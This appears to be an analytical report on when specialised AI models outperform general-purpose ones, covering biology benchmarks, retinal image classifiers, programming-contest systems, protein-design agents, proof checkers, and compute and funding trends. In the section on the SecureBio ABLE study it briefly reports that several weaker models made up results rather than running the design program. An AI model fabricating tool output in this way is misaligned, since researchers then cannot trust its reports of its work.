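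Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than the specialised model, Biology-Instruction, on 17 of 21 biological tasks, averaging 52.45 against 39.24. The largest gap was in predicting protein fluorescence (78.14 against 2.57). Biology-Instruction had probably not learned that task, so the gap is a poor measure of what breadth or size adds. Without it, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead falls from 13.2 points to 10.1. Its median lead over all 21 tasks was 7.3 points. Biology-Instruction was much better at sorting RNA molecules into families (63.09 against 34.50) and at predicting whether an RNA molecule and a protein interact (74.26 against 58.51).

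The laboratory attributes the overall result to Intern-S1-Pro's size and stronger general reasoning. But the developers also rewrote the biological data in more fluent language and continued the model's pre-training on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. Any of these could have produced the gain. Training the small model on the rewritten data would show how much the wording mattered, and training a trillion-parameter model on biology alone would separate the effect of size from the effect of broader training data.

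Large general-purpose models did poorly on the benchmark without the biological data. Four such models, which presumably had not trained on this collection, averaged between 6.2 and 12.0. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored less than a third as much as the specialised model. Yet Gemini 3 Pro beat Intern-S1-Pro on questions about microscope images, 69.0 to 63.3, and narrowly on earth science. Developers of general-purpose models can find plenty of scientific figures and explanations on the internet, but far fewer raw sequences paired with laboratory measurements.

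Intern-S1-Pro also has a separate component for long signals, such as recordings of brain activity or animal calls. It cuts each signal into segments and sets their length according to the signal and its sampling rate, so the model can handle signals of one to a million values. The general-purpose models received the same signals as text or pictures. On one of nine tasks, Intern-S1-Pro scored 88.3 and the best general-purpose model scored 17.9, while on another the scores were 65.6 and 64.1. Most of the general-purpose models were small or older ones, such as GPT-5 mini, so the largest gaps may overstate the value of the special component.

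### Eye images or ordinary photographs

Developers of medical image classifiers often start from a network already trained on other images. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, tested whether those images need to be medical. For each of four diagnostic tasks, they fine-tuned 12 or 13 networks with the same images and almost the same training settings. The specialised starting point was RETFound, a 303-million-parameter network trained on retinal images. Most of the others had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 everyday categories.

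| Task | Best result from ordinary images (% correct) | Best result from retinal images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cross-sectional scans into eight classes | 97.96 | 97.29 |
| Grading swelling caused by diabetes | 99.24 | 99.06 |
| Detecting glaucoma | 93.19 | 92.57 |
| Grading retinal damage caused by diabetes | 69.61 | 71.15 |

The networks in the middle column have fewer than 29 million parameters, about a tenth as many as RETFound. They matched RETFound on the first three tasks, but the results don't establish that they beat it. The second task has only 2,264 images in total, so a gap of 0.18 points amounts to four images at most. Isztl and colleagues also trained each network only once and reported its best validation score from any point in training, so luck could have affected the results. For glaucoma, RETFound was ahead on a measure that gives rare diagnoses as much weight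 as common ones.

The networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pre-training images. One design, SwinV2-tiny, was trained both with and without ImageNet pre-training, which gives a better-controlled comparison. ImageNet pre-training raised its accuracy by 14 to 20 points on the three tasks that use colour photographs of the eye. Retinal pre-training beat the best ordinary pre-training on only one task, by 1.5 points. A network can apparently learn most of what it needs from ordinary photographs before it is trained on labelled eye images.

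RETFound performed best on the hardest task, which requires a network to grade damage on a five-level scale using small signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels. Isztl and colleagues suggest that specialised pre-training helps with such fine distinctions, although one task out of four is weak evidence for a general rule.

The eye results may differ from the biology results because retinal photographs are more like common training data than protein sequences are. A photograph of a retina has edges, colours and textures like any other photograph, whereas a protein sequence has almost nothing in common with an English sentence. Pre-training on ImageNet also helped less with the greyscale cross-sectional scans than with colour photographs, adding 5 points on average rather than 9 to 18. This fits the same explanation, but networks without pre-training already did well on the scans, so there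 was less left to gain.

### The same programming contest

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system that OpenAI tuned for one programming contest with its next general-purpose model. OpenAI built the system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). To make it, OpenAI gave o1, a general-purpose reasoning model, more reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing among many attempted solutions.

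The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs that it had also generated. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, then ranked the groups with a formula that accounted for failed tests and a learned estimate of quality. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants have.

OpenAI measured the effect of each step in simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that gives programmers ratings similar to those in chess.

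| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| With extra training on programming | 1807 |
| Also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| With the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
| o3, without the procedure | 2724 |

Extra training added 134 points and the selection procedure another 407, so most of the gain from specialising came without changing the model itself. The later model o3 then beat o1-ioi by 510 points, almost as much as the 541 points o1-ioi had gained over o1.

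In the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, roughly the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 with only 50 submissions. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check a faster one, which is part of what the hand-designed procedure does.

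Both systems faced the same test problems and submission limit, but OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power and on more recent data. The paper doesn't state how much of that training used programming problems, so o3 may be more specialised in programming than the term "general-purpose" suggests. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, but reports that the training data predate it and that a search found none of the contest problems in them. Like BloombergGPT's loss of its lead in finance, the result can't show which approach would do better with equal computing power.

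A hand-designed procedure can still improve a given model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied one to gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups, much as o1-ioi did. With this method, the model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad, which they describe as a first for an open-weight model. o1-ioi itself was out of date within months, but its approach worked again with a newer model.

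Developers can also specialise a system by restricting what it may output. In *When Smaller Models Win*, republished by O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) points out that chatbots often make illegal chess moves, and that anyone who runs their own model can block them. Jeong and colleagues used the same method when they restricted output to permitted answer letters. Rosenblat also trained a chess model with 15 million parameters from scratch on a Mac mini, and it predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. He didn't give a general-purpose model the same task, so the experiment can't show what specialising added. Predicting what a person will play is also a different skill from finding the best move.

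### When specialising pays

When model size is fixed, specialised training helps if it supplies something the base model lacks. A user who can afford a larger model could use that instead, and the results for FitOne at different sizes show how the two options compare.

| Parameters | CSCS, Qwen3 | CSCS, FitOne | ACSM-EP, Qwen3 | ACSM-EP, FitOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 63.80 | 65.15 | 47.35 | 52.40 |
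| 8 billion | 69.64 | 78.51 | 51.59 | 56.79 |
| 14 billion | 74.10 | 80.65 | 58.42 | 64.30 |
| 32 billion | 78.20 | 83.68 | 69.85 | 76.35 |

Moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 32-billion-parameter version raised the CSCS score almost exactly as much as specialising the smaller version did. On the ACSM-EP exam, the larger general-purpose model scored 13 points higher than the specialised smaller one. Specialising is therefore most valuable when the model has to be small, for example to run on a phone or a hospital's own computers.

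Specialising helped the larger base models slightly more than the smaller ones on the ACSM-EP exam, adding 6 to 6.5 points to the two larger models and about 5 points to the two smaller ones. If the same holds for successive generations of models, a specialised version will improve at the same rate as its base and keep a roughly constant lead, provided that its developers repeat the specialised training on each better base. Otherwise it will lose its lead, as o1-ioi did. The evidence for a constant lead is indirect, however, because these models differ in size, not age, and newer base models may already have been trained on the same textbooks.

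FitOne-32B scored only 1.0 point more on the CSCS exam, and 1.3 points more on the ACSM-EP, than the best of six larger or newer general-purpose models from other developers. Several of the six were the cheaper versions in their families, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, so a flagship model might have scored higher than FitOne-32B.

A specialised model keeps its advantage for longer when its inputs are unusual, because a general-purpose model can't make up for missing biological data by being larger. But the advantage lasts only while developers of larger models leave that data out of training. After Shanghai AI Laboratory included the biological collection in Intern-S1-Pro's training, the larger model overtook the specialised one on most tasks.

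Private data are harder to copy. The small models that did well in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* were trained on hospital notes, whereas most of the models with disappointing results in Jeong and colleagues' tests were trained on public articles. Rad AI's radiology model was also trained on private data, in this case years of reports by the radiologists who later judged it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used private data on a larger scale in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, training models of up to 7 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health and 627 billion tokens from the internet.

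Co-author Eric Oermann's team later found that general-purpose models beat clinical products at answering doctors' questions. The two positions are compatible because medical knowledge is in textbooks and journals that any developer can use, while decisions about beds, staff and discharges depend on records that stay inside the hospital. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can therefore expect to keep its advantage on operational tasks through several generations of general-purpose models, but probably not on medical questions.

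## General-purpose models that use specialised ones

Developers can connect a general-purpose language model to specialised programs and let it run them. The combination can do well on tasks that the language model could not do alone, which makes it harder to say which kind of model is improving.

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on what it writes. The software sends the model a goal and a list of programs it may use. The model writes a plan and, in a fixed format, a request to run one of the programs, for example to predict a protein's structure. The software runs the program and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either writes another request or gives its final answer. Developers call a model that works in this loop an agent.

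### A protein-design run

*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around Rosetta, a program that simulates the physics of proteins. The agent's main task is the reverse of structure prediction. It receives a backbone shape and has to find an amino acid sequence that folds into it.

The researchers, rather than the agent, chose the backbones. They used eight published structures of 74 to 125 amino acids, and picked only ones released after mid-May 2025 so that rival programs were less likely to have trained on them. They then replaced every amino acid with glycine, the simplest one, which left only the backbone's shape.

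At each step, the language model reads a summary of the current designs and picks one of three actions. It can have Rosetta search for better amino acids, shift the backbone slightly, or go back to an earlier step. The software returns instructions for that action, and the model fills in the details, such as the maximum number of prolines. Rosetta then runs the action many times in parallel, with random variation, to produce 128 candidates.

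ESMFold, a fast structure predictor, estimates how each candidate would fold. The software keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs among closeness to the target shape, ESMFold's confidence and Rosetta's estimate of stability, and the next step starts from those. If an action fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. A run ends after 30 queries to the language model and about 2,000 designs. To check the best designs, the researchers predicted their folds with AlphaFold 3 and simulated a microsecond of motion for some of them.

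The root-mean-square distance (RMSD) measures closeness to the target. It equals √(average of d²), where d is each atom's distance from its intended position.

| Method | Average RMSD (ångströms) | Language-model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.571 | $0.13 |
| ProteinMPNN | 0.581 | none |
| Agent with GPT-5 | 0.608 | $0.33 |
| Agent with Qwen3 235B | 0.610 | $0.03 |
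| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.620 | $0.67 |
| Random choice of actions | 0.645 | none |
| BoltzGen | 0.659 | none |
| Agent with Qwen3 30B | 0.686 | $0.02 |
| Better of two human-written procedures | 1.028 | none |

ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen are specialised networks that propose sequences for a given backbone. Teneggi and colleagues conclude that the agent is on par with them, within a tolerance of 0.20 ångströms. The agent needs far more computing because each run includes thousands of physics simulations. It also incurs language model fees, while the specialised networks cost almost nothing to run.

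The AlphaFold 3 check was less favourable to the agent, with an RMSD of 0.8 ångströms for the agent with GPT-5 and 0.5 for ProteinMPNN. ESMFold had both guided the agent's search and scored the results in the table, which may have inflated the agent's scores there. The human-written procedures are also a weak comparison, because they represent a scientist's first few days of work and the researchers did not adapt them to each protein.

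The agent has a clearer advantage on tasks for which no specialised network exists. Teneggi and colleagues asked it to place a rare, chemically modified amino acid in the core of a protein. ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen handle only the 20 standard amino acids, but Rosetta can model others. On the hardest of four proteins, about 14.5% of the agent's designs met the requirement when it used GPT-5, compared with none from the human-written procedure.

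### How much the language model contributed

On standard amino acids, most of the agent's success came from Rosetta and the repeated selection of good designs. Choosing actions at random gave an RMSD of 0.645 ångströms, only 0.02 to 0.07 worse than the four larger language models. Most of that gap came from one backbone on which random choices did badly. On the other seven backbones, random choices averaged 0.60, slightly better than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B but still behind Gemini 2.5 Flash.

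The software between the language model and Rosetta also mattered a lot. In one run the model reasoned correctly that the protein should have fewer prolines, then wrote a rule that rewarded extra ones. Rosetta's notation for such rules is so unusual that GPT-5, the best model at writing them, got only about 70% right. Teneggi and colleagues then designed a simpler notation, which raised every model they tested to at least 98% without improving the language models or Rosetta.

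Language models can perform very differently with the same tools. *BioDesignBench*, a benchmark from the Romero Lab at Duke University, has 76 protein design tasks, including designing antibodies, enzymes and fluorescent proteins (Kim and Romero, 2026, *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*). With the same 17 tools and no extra guidance, DeepSeek V3 scored 60.4 out of 100, GPT-5 55.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1. A fixed program that ran the tools without a language model scored 54.2, and a human expert scored 61.2.

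Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on 75 of the 76 tasks, although the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in Agent Rosetta. Pro probably failed because it couldn't work with the benchmark's software, not because it lacked biological knowledge, so its score is weak evidence about its ability to design proteins.

Romero Lab also found that the agents evaluate their designs too little, using scoring tools only about 14% as intensively as experts do. When the lab required them to evaluate each design in at least three ways, DeepSeek V3 gained 9.3 points on a subset of 18 tasks and GPT-5 gained 15.9. But about two thirds of DeepSeek V3's gain, and nearly all of GPT-5's, came from points for choosing and ordering tools sensibly. Neither model gained points for the quality of its designs, so the experiment does not show that following a better procedure led to better proteins.

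### Which steps agents manage

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) scored the stages of a design project separately in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wanted to know whether language models make biological design tools easier to misuse. They withheld the details of the task because of the risk of misuse.

Seven of the 15 models tested, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every part of the task. Of the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Both always looked up information successfully and chose a suitable program, and they usually ran the programs and interpreted the output well. They did much worse at devising a design strategy, which requires combining biological theory with evidence from earlier work. Several weaker models stopped early or made up results instead of running the program.

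The 11 human experts in the study matched or beat nearly all the models at operating a design program, but scored lower than most models at writing an overall plan within an hour. Writing an overall plan therefore seems easier for language models than deciding what to change in a particular protein.

A few weak steps can make a long project likely to fail. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing a project by multiplying the success rates of its eight steps. Gemini 3 Pro got four of the steps right every time, but its estimated chance of completing the project is only about 3%. This estimate is rough because it counts only perfect scores, and because the researchers supplied correct answers from earlier steps rather than letting mistakes accumulate.

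### Removing tools and past results

*Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent's components contribute by removing them. Claude and GPT models proposed small changes to an antibody under ten sets of instructions. In some runs the models had tools for measuring properties such as charge and predicted structure, and in some they were shown earlier antibodies with scores for how strongly each was predicted to bind.

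Tools helped the agents follow the instructions but reduced the share of designs predicted to bind better than the starting antibody by 4.2 percentage points. Past results raised that share by 10.5 points, but the agents then followed the instructions less closely. This is likely because the tools measured what the instructions asked for, while only the past results contained information about binding.

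In a longer, ten-round test, the full agent did about as well as Bayesian optimisation, an established statistical method for choosing which designs to try next. All the binding scores came from a specialised model trained on laboratory data, so nobody knows whether the new antibodies would bind as predicted. Some Claude models refused up to 60% of requests in certain conditions, and leaving out those requests could have distorted the comparison.

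### Dividing the credit

The antibody study also shows why it is hard to say how much each component contributed. The table gives the share of designs that met every instruction, averaged over six model settings.

| | Without past results | With past results |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 78.7% | 60.8% |
| With tools | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Adding tools raised the share by 20.8 percentage points for agents without past results and by 38.8 points for agents with them. Adding past results lowered the share by 17.8 points for agents without tools and made almost no difference for agents with tools.

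The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each component's effect over every possible order of adding the components. Tools get (20.8 + 38.8) / 2 = 29.8 points, and past results get (−17.8 + 0.2) / 2 = −8.8. The two add up to 21.0, the difference between having both and having neither.

The number of combinations doubles with each component, so an agent with 17 tools has 131,072 possible sets of tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) makes the calculation practical by testing only a sample of the sets. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent with a small language model. Access to tools helped by far the most, while a planning component made the agent worse on average. On mathematics word problems, the agent scored 43% with the best three components and 24% with all five, though the test had only 100 questions.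 In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), the gain from improving all parts of an agent's instructions together was far smaller than the sum of the gains from improving each part alone.

Removing a tool is a good way to measure what it contributes, because an agent can run without one of its tools. Researchers can't remove the language model, since nothing would be left to run the tools. They have to replace it with something else, such as random choices, a fixed program or another language model.

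### A proof checker as the specialised program

Formal mathematics is a clearer example because its specialised checker is almost never wrong. AlphaProof used the formal language Lean, in which a small core program called the kernel checks every completed proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model working in Lean is given what remains to be proved, writes a step, and gets feedback from the checker on whether the step worked.

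*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines Lean with a general-purpose model and a specialised prover (a language model trained to write Lean proofs). The prover first makes four attempts at the whole problem. If they fail, the general-purpose model writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps. Lean can check that the outline would prove the theorem if its gaps were filled. The prover then attempts each gap, the general-purpose model tries the remaining gaps, and the system splits any still unsolved into smaller pieces.

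Hilbert solved 70% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The best publicly available prover solved about 13% on its own. General-purpose models can solve about 83% in ordinary language, according to human graders, so Hilbert closed most of the gap between formal proofs and ordinary-language solutions.

The specialised prover may not be essential. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) describes Delta Prover, which uses only a general-purpose model and Lean. It solved 95.9% of miniF2F, an easier set of competition problems. Varambally and colleagues cite 49.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a system, after the same number of attempts. Most of the difference probably came from splitting up problems and using Lean's feedback.

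Protein designers have no checker as reliable as Lean. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs would work, and a structure predictor accepts 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. It would accept 9 good designs and 99 bad ones, so about 8% of those it accepts would work. Generating more designs would not raise that percentage, whereas a mathematician can let an agent make thousands of attempts at a proof and trust the one that Lean accepts.

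Designers therefore still need laboratory tests. Adaptyv, which sells such tests, measured 1,320 proteins that Anthropic's Claude models had designed with public tools, and 354 (26.8%) bound their targets. Adaptyv reports a hit rate of 80% on one target, compared with 38.3% in an earlier competition it held. Claude may have had newer design tools than the contestants, so the improvement may not all come from progress in language models.

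### Swapping each half

Researchers could separate the contributions of the language model and the specialised tool by testing an old and a new version of each in all four combinations. The tasks, the connecting software and the number of attempts would have to stay the same.

Hilbert comes closest, because Varambally and colleagues tried two general-purpose models with two provers. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems solved.

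| | DeepSeek-Prover (7 billion parameters) | Goedel-Prover (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Prover alone, four attempts | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 99.2% |

Replacing Gemini Flash with Gemini Pro raised the score by 1.7 points with DeepSeek-Prover and 4.5 with Goedel-Prover. Replacing DeepSeek-Prover with Goedel-Prover lowered the score by 2.0 points with Flash and raised it by 0.8 with Pro, although Goedel-Prover was 13.3 points better on its own. The choice of general-purpose model thus mattered more than the choice of prover. But these scores are close to the maximum, and a gap of 0.8 points is only two problems. Testing the same four combinations on PutnamBench would be more informative. The two versions of Gemini also differ mainly in size, so measuring progress over time would require models from different years.

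Two other studies, Agent Rosetta and BioDesignBench, change the language model but keep the same tools. Romero Lab also lets outside developers connect their own versions of the 17 tools and run them with an unchanged language model, which would show the effect of changing only the tools. Adaptyv tested designs from two Claude models that had the same tools, but has not published separate results for each model. *LLM-Assisted versus Agentic Approaches to De Novo Minibinder Design* compares a researcher who made every scientific decision, with a language model's help, to an agent working mostly alone. The researcher produced 15 high-confidence designs, and the agent presented its top 41. Those counts may reflect different standards, so they don't show which approach was better.

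### How the slower part limits the whole

If a language model sets up a design task correctly 90% of the time, and the specialised tool it uses then succeeds 30% of the time, together they succeed 27% of the time. A perfect language model would raise that only to 30%, while a tool twice as good would raise it to 54%. If the language model set up the task correctly only 10% of the time, improving the tool would achieve little. Improving either part helps, but most of the benefit comes from improving the weaker one.

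In protein work, whether the general-purpose agent or the specialised tool is the weaker part depends on the task. Structure predictors are already very accurate on typical single proteins, so further gains would have to come mainly from better choices about what to design and test. But programs in the 2024 contest did poorly at ranking small molecules by binding strength, and an agent that relied on such rankings would repeat their mistakes however well it planned.

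A general-purpose model that can use a specialised one is also less limited by being worse at the specialised task. A language model that can run Stockfish doesn't need to play chess well itself, and an agent can use a better protein predictor as soon as someone connects it. Scores for agents with tools can therefore jump without any improvement in the language model, or stay flat while it improves, if the tool limits the agent's performance. Using such scores to measure general-purpose progress requires keeping the tools fixed, and using them to measure specialised progress requires keeping the language model fixed.

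## Data, compute and money behind each kind of model

Much of the progress in general-purpose models has come from using more computing power. Biology models use far less of it, and their developers could often afford more, but they are short of measured data. Different factors therefore limit how long each kind of model can keep improving at its recent rate.

### Training compute

xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 had the largest known training run of any language model, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also surveyed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Those whose training compute it could estimate used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations, so Grok 4 used about 500 times as many as the largest of them. Epoch describes the gap more loosely as two orders of magnitude, or about 100 times.

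Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters, is a very large project by the standards of biology. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, its training data included 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes. NVIDIA gave the scientists access to 2,000 of its H100 chips. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million such chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

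Epoch AI estimated how fast the largest protein models have grown since a slowdown in 2021 and 2022. It separated protein language models from specialised predictors such as AlphaFold, which use about a tenth as much compute.

| Kind of model | Largest runs (operations) | Recent growth per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 5 × 10^26 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |
| Protein language models | about 10^24 | 3.7 times | 2.0 to 6.0 |
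| Specialised protein models | about 10^23 | 2.2 times | 1.1 to 7.4 |

At the central rates, the gap between language models and protein language models doubles every 2.3 years. The protein rates are rough, because each comes from fewer than 20 models. When Epoch used the ten largest models at any time instead of the four largest, the rate for protein language models fell to 2.7 and the rate for specialised models rose to 4.3.

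### Catch-up growth

Villalobos and Atanasov, of Epoch AI, found that biology models scaled rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. An earlier Epoch AI report, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, estimated that their compute grew by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years.

A field that starts small can grow at such a pace until it nears the limit of its budget. Suppose a laboratory's largest training run costs $5,000 and it can afford one costing $5 million. It can increase its spending tenfold each year for three years. After that, unless its budget rises, its runs can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Chips have recently delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the laboratory's growth would drop from tenfold to about 1.5-fold a year.

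The slowdown in biology fits this account, but developers may instead have stopped enlarging their models because larger ones no longer worked better. The biggest protein language models, for example, were worse than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations.

If both kinds of model kept growing at constant rates, the time until biology models caught up would be:

years = ln(gap) / ln(growth of biology models / growth of language models)

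If the gap is 100-fold, the smaller estimate, and biology models grow 9-fold a year, the middle of the old range, they would catch up with language models in ln 100 / ln(9/5), or 7.8 years. At their recent rate of 3.7-fold a year, they would never catch up, because language models are growing faster, at 5-fold a year. At 6-fold a year, the top of the uncertainty range, catching up would take 25 years.

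Nobody could pay for the training run that the 7.8-year answer implies, so it is not a forecast. If the largest biology run grew ninefold a year for 7.8 years, it would be 30 million times its present size. Epoch AI puts the present cost in the high millions of dollars. Even if it is only $5 million, and chips keep getting cheaper at the recent pace, the final run would cost more than $6 trillion. Capital spending on all AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

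The compute used to train language models can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely either. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. To sustain fivefold growth, the largest training runs must use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips or last longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could respond by using more chips per run. If the largest run used 1% of the available chips and that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in under seven years.

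### Where training data come from

Epoch AI considers data a tighter constraint on biological AI than compute. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of measured structures, is the most common training set in its survey. Sequences are much cheaper to obtain than measured structures, and Epoch counted about 7 billion protein sequences in an earlier report. This difference may be one reason protein language models, which need only sequences, have grown faster than structure predictors.

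Sequences can't fully replace measurements, though. They show which proteins evolution has kept, but not the proteins' shapes or how well they work under particular conditions. The shortage of measurements is worst for RNA, and programs still predict RNA shapes poorly.

Developers of image upscalers can make training examples almost for free. They take any sharp photograph, shrink it with the standard formula, and use the original as the right answer. A photograph of 2,000 by 1,400 pixels contains 35 separate squares of 256 by 256 pixels, so 2 million photographs provide about 70 million examples. The method works only for damage that a program can imitate. To train a network to repair old film, developers have to guess how the film decayed, because there may be no undamaged copy.

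| Domain | Source of new examples | Limit on supply | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single protein structures | Laboratory measurements, helped by sequences | Months of work per structure | Almost none, probably because of a ceiling |
| RNA structures | Laboratory measurements | Very few new structures | None from 2022 to 2024 |
| Image upscaling | Shrunken photographs | Almost none | Large for one team, little for most |
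| Chess | Positions that engines play and score | Computing power | Steady |
| Weather | Observations of past weather | One new day of weather per day | A leap, then mixed results |

A shortage of data probably explains why RNA prediction has stalled, but it can't explain every stall in the table. Most upscaling teams have made little progress on fidelity despite an almost unlimited supply of photographs. Prediction of single proteins stalled after the programs had learned most of what the score measures. More data would therefore help most where predictions are still poor and measurements are rare, as with RNA.

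General-purpose developers also need data they can't copy from the internet, but many of the gaps in their data are cheaper to fill. A developer that lacks examples of good legal reasoning can pay lawyers to write some in hours rather than months. In a July 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor report that large AI companies are hiring knowledge workers to add this kind of expertise to their training data.

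### What the money buys

Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. In its announcement, the company said it would spend the money on its drug-design models, its own drug candidates and new staff, so only part of it will pay for AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Isomorphic's funding round would have covered about 19 days of that spending.

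OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025 and raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

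These companies also spend money on answering customers' requests, which doesn't directly improve their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use. The $5.93 billion is nearly three times Isomorphic's funding round.

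Isomorphic's funding is small only by comparison. If a training run of 10^24 operations costs up to $10 million, Isomorphic's $2.1 billion would pay for at least 200 of them. It could train a far larger model than any known biology model if it expected size alone to solve the problem. This supports Epoch's view that data matter more than compute, although Isomorphic doesn't disclose how much compute it uses.

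General-purpose laboratories may run into financial limits sooner. Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic now spends at a rate of about $40 billion a year. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring that to $640 billion, well over half of what the whole industry now invests annually.

Anthropic's contracts so far imply slower growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts the company's commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion. Only $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, which is less than double its current rate of spending. Actual spending could be higher, since Anthropic recently bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity when demand exceeded its supply, and the total excludes large chip purchases it plans to make.

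The commitments are nearly seven times Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, so it needs continued revenue growth or more outside money to meet them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI also raised its projected compute bill, by $256 billion between February and July. Investors have so far funded rapid growth, but a few more years of growth at the same rate would require more money than any group of investors has ever provided.

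### Why a cheap specialised model can be the better purchase

A customer doesn't need the best model if a cheaper one is accurate enough. Suppose a company processes a million invoices a year. A general-purpose model costs 14 cents per invoice and gets 4% wrong. A small specialised model costs 1 cent per invoice and gets 6% wrong, after a one-off $50,000 for fine-tuning. In the first year the small model saves $80,000 and makes 20,000 more mistakes, so it is the better purchase if a mistake costs less than $4 to correct. A mistake on an invoice may well cost less than that, but a mistake on a cancer scan would cost more.

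The Economist's *Faith in God-like large language models is waning*, from September 2025, sets out the commercial case for small models. According to a paper by NVIDIA researchers that it cites, a model with 7 billion parameters can be 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one up to 25 times its size. Small models can also run on a company's own computers, and the smallest don't need graphics processors. IBM's Docling, which turns documents such as receipts into data, uses a model with about 250 million parameters.

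The Economist also argued that progress in the largest models was slowing, citing the muted reception of GPT-5. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by more than 12 points since then, which is evidence against a slowdown. The cost argument doesn't depend on a slowdown, because a small model that is good enough for invoices remains good enough when a larger one gets better at mathematics.

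Kari Briski, an NVIDIA executive, told The Economist that the researchers' paper did not represent the company's strategy. She said the largest models are better at the hardest jobs, and that better large models are more useful for training small ones. If she is right, small models depend on continued spending by the general-purpose laboratories, and their low price excludes much of the cost of improving the large models they rely on.

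A specialised model's lead in quality can be very brief. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor describe how the legal AI company Harvey and its partner Fireworks AI fine-tuned Kimi 2.6, a cheap Chinese model, by testing it on legal tasks and training it only on its correct answers. Its performance rose by about 40%, to the level of the leading models at an eleventh of the cost. But days before they published their results, Anthropic released a new Opus model that did better on the same tests.

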